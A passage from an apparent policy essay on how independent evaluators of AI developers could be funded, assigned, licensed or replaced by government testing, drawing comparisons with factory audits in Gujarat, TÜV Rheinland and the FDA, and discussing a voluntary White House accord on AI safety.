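Donors can fund an evaluator so that it takes no fee from developers, as they do for METR, but they can't give it access to the developers' systems. While drafting and editing their report on OpenAI, METR and Redwood worried that it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in, and a larger donation would not have removed that worry.

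In the long term, Anthropic prefers paying evaluators from pooled money, which would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one client. But if each developer still chose its own evaluator, lenient evaluators would attract more work. The Gujarat experiment tested pooled fees only together with random assignment and repeat measurements.

Random assignment is harder with AI developers than with factories. Few organisations have the expertise, and Goodfire's specialists in how models work internally could not simply do the work of Apollo's specialists, or the reverse. A developer also has a legitimate interest in vetting anyone who will see its secrets. A fund could let the developer reject an assigned evaluator for a stated security reason, and the fund could publish the number of rejections.

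If governments tested AI systems, developers would no longer choose or pay their evaluators. The Food and Drug Administration can insist on seeing a company's full trial data because the company needs its approval. A government laboratory that tests AI models by invitation has no such power, and must also compete with developers for staff. Public agencies can also fail. The French medicines agency took more than seven years to discover that PIP's implants contained the wrong gel. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, a concern that applies equally to a single government tester.

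Licensed bodies would have to prove their competence, and the authority could revoke a dishonest body's licence. But TÜV Rheinland and Gujarat's auditors had official authorisation, and the firms they inspected still chose and paid them. Licensing is therefore likely to help mainly if the authority also repeats some of the evaluations, as the colleges did with audits in Gujarat.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, doesn't specify which of these remedies to use. The one-page document lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but, Reuters reports, doesn't specify how the reviews should work. The accord is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord.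 A developer can thus claim to honour the accord while selecting its own evaluators and negotiating terms with each of them.

A developer could end an evaluator's access even if donors or a pooled fund paid for the evaluation. It would lose that power only if the law required it to admit an evaluator and it could not choose a more accommodating one instead.
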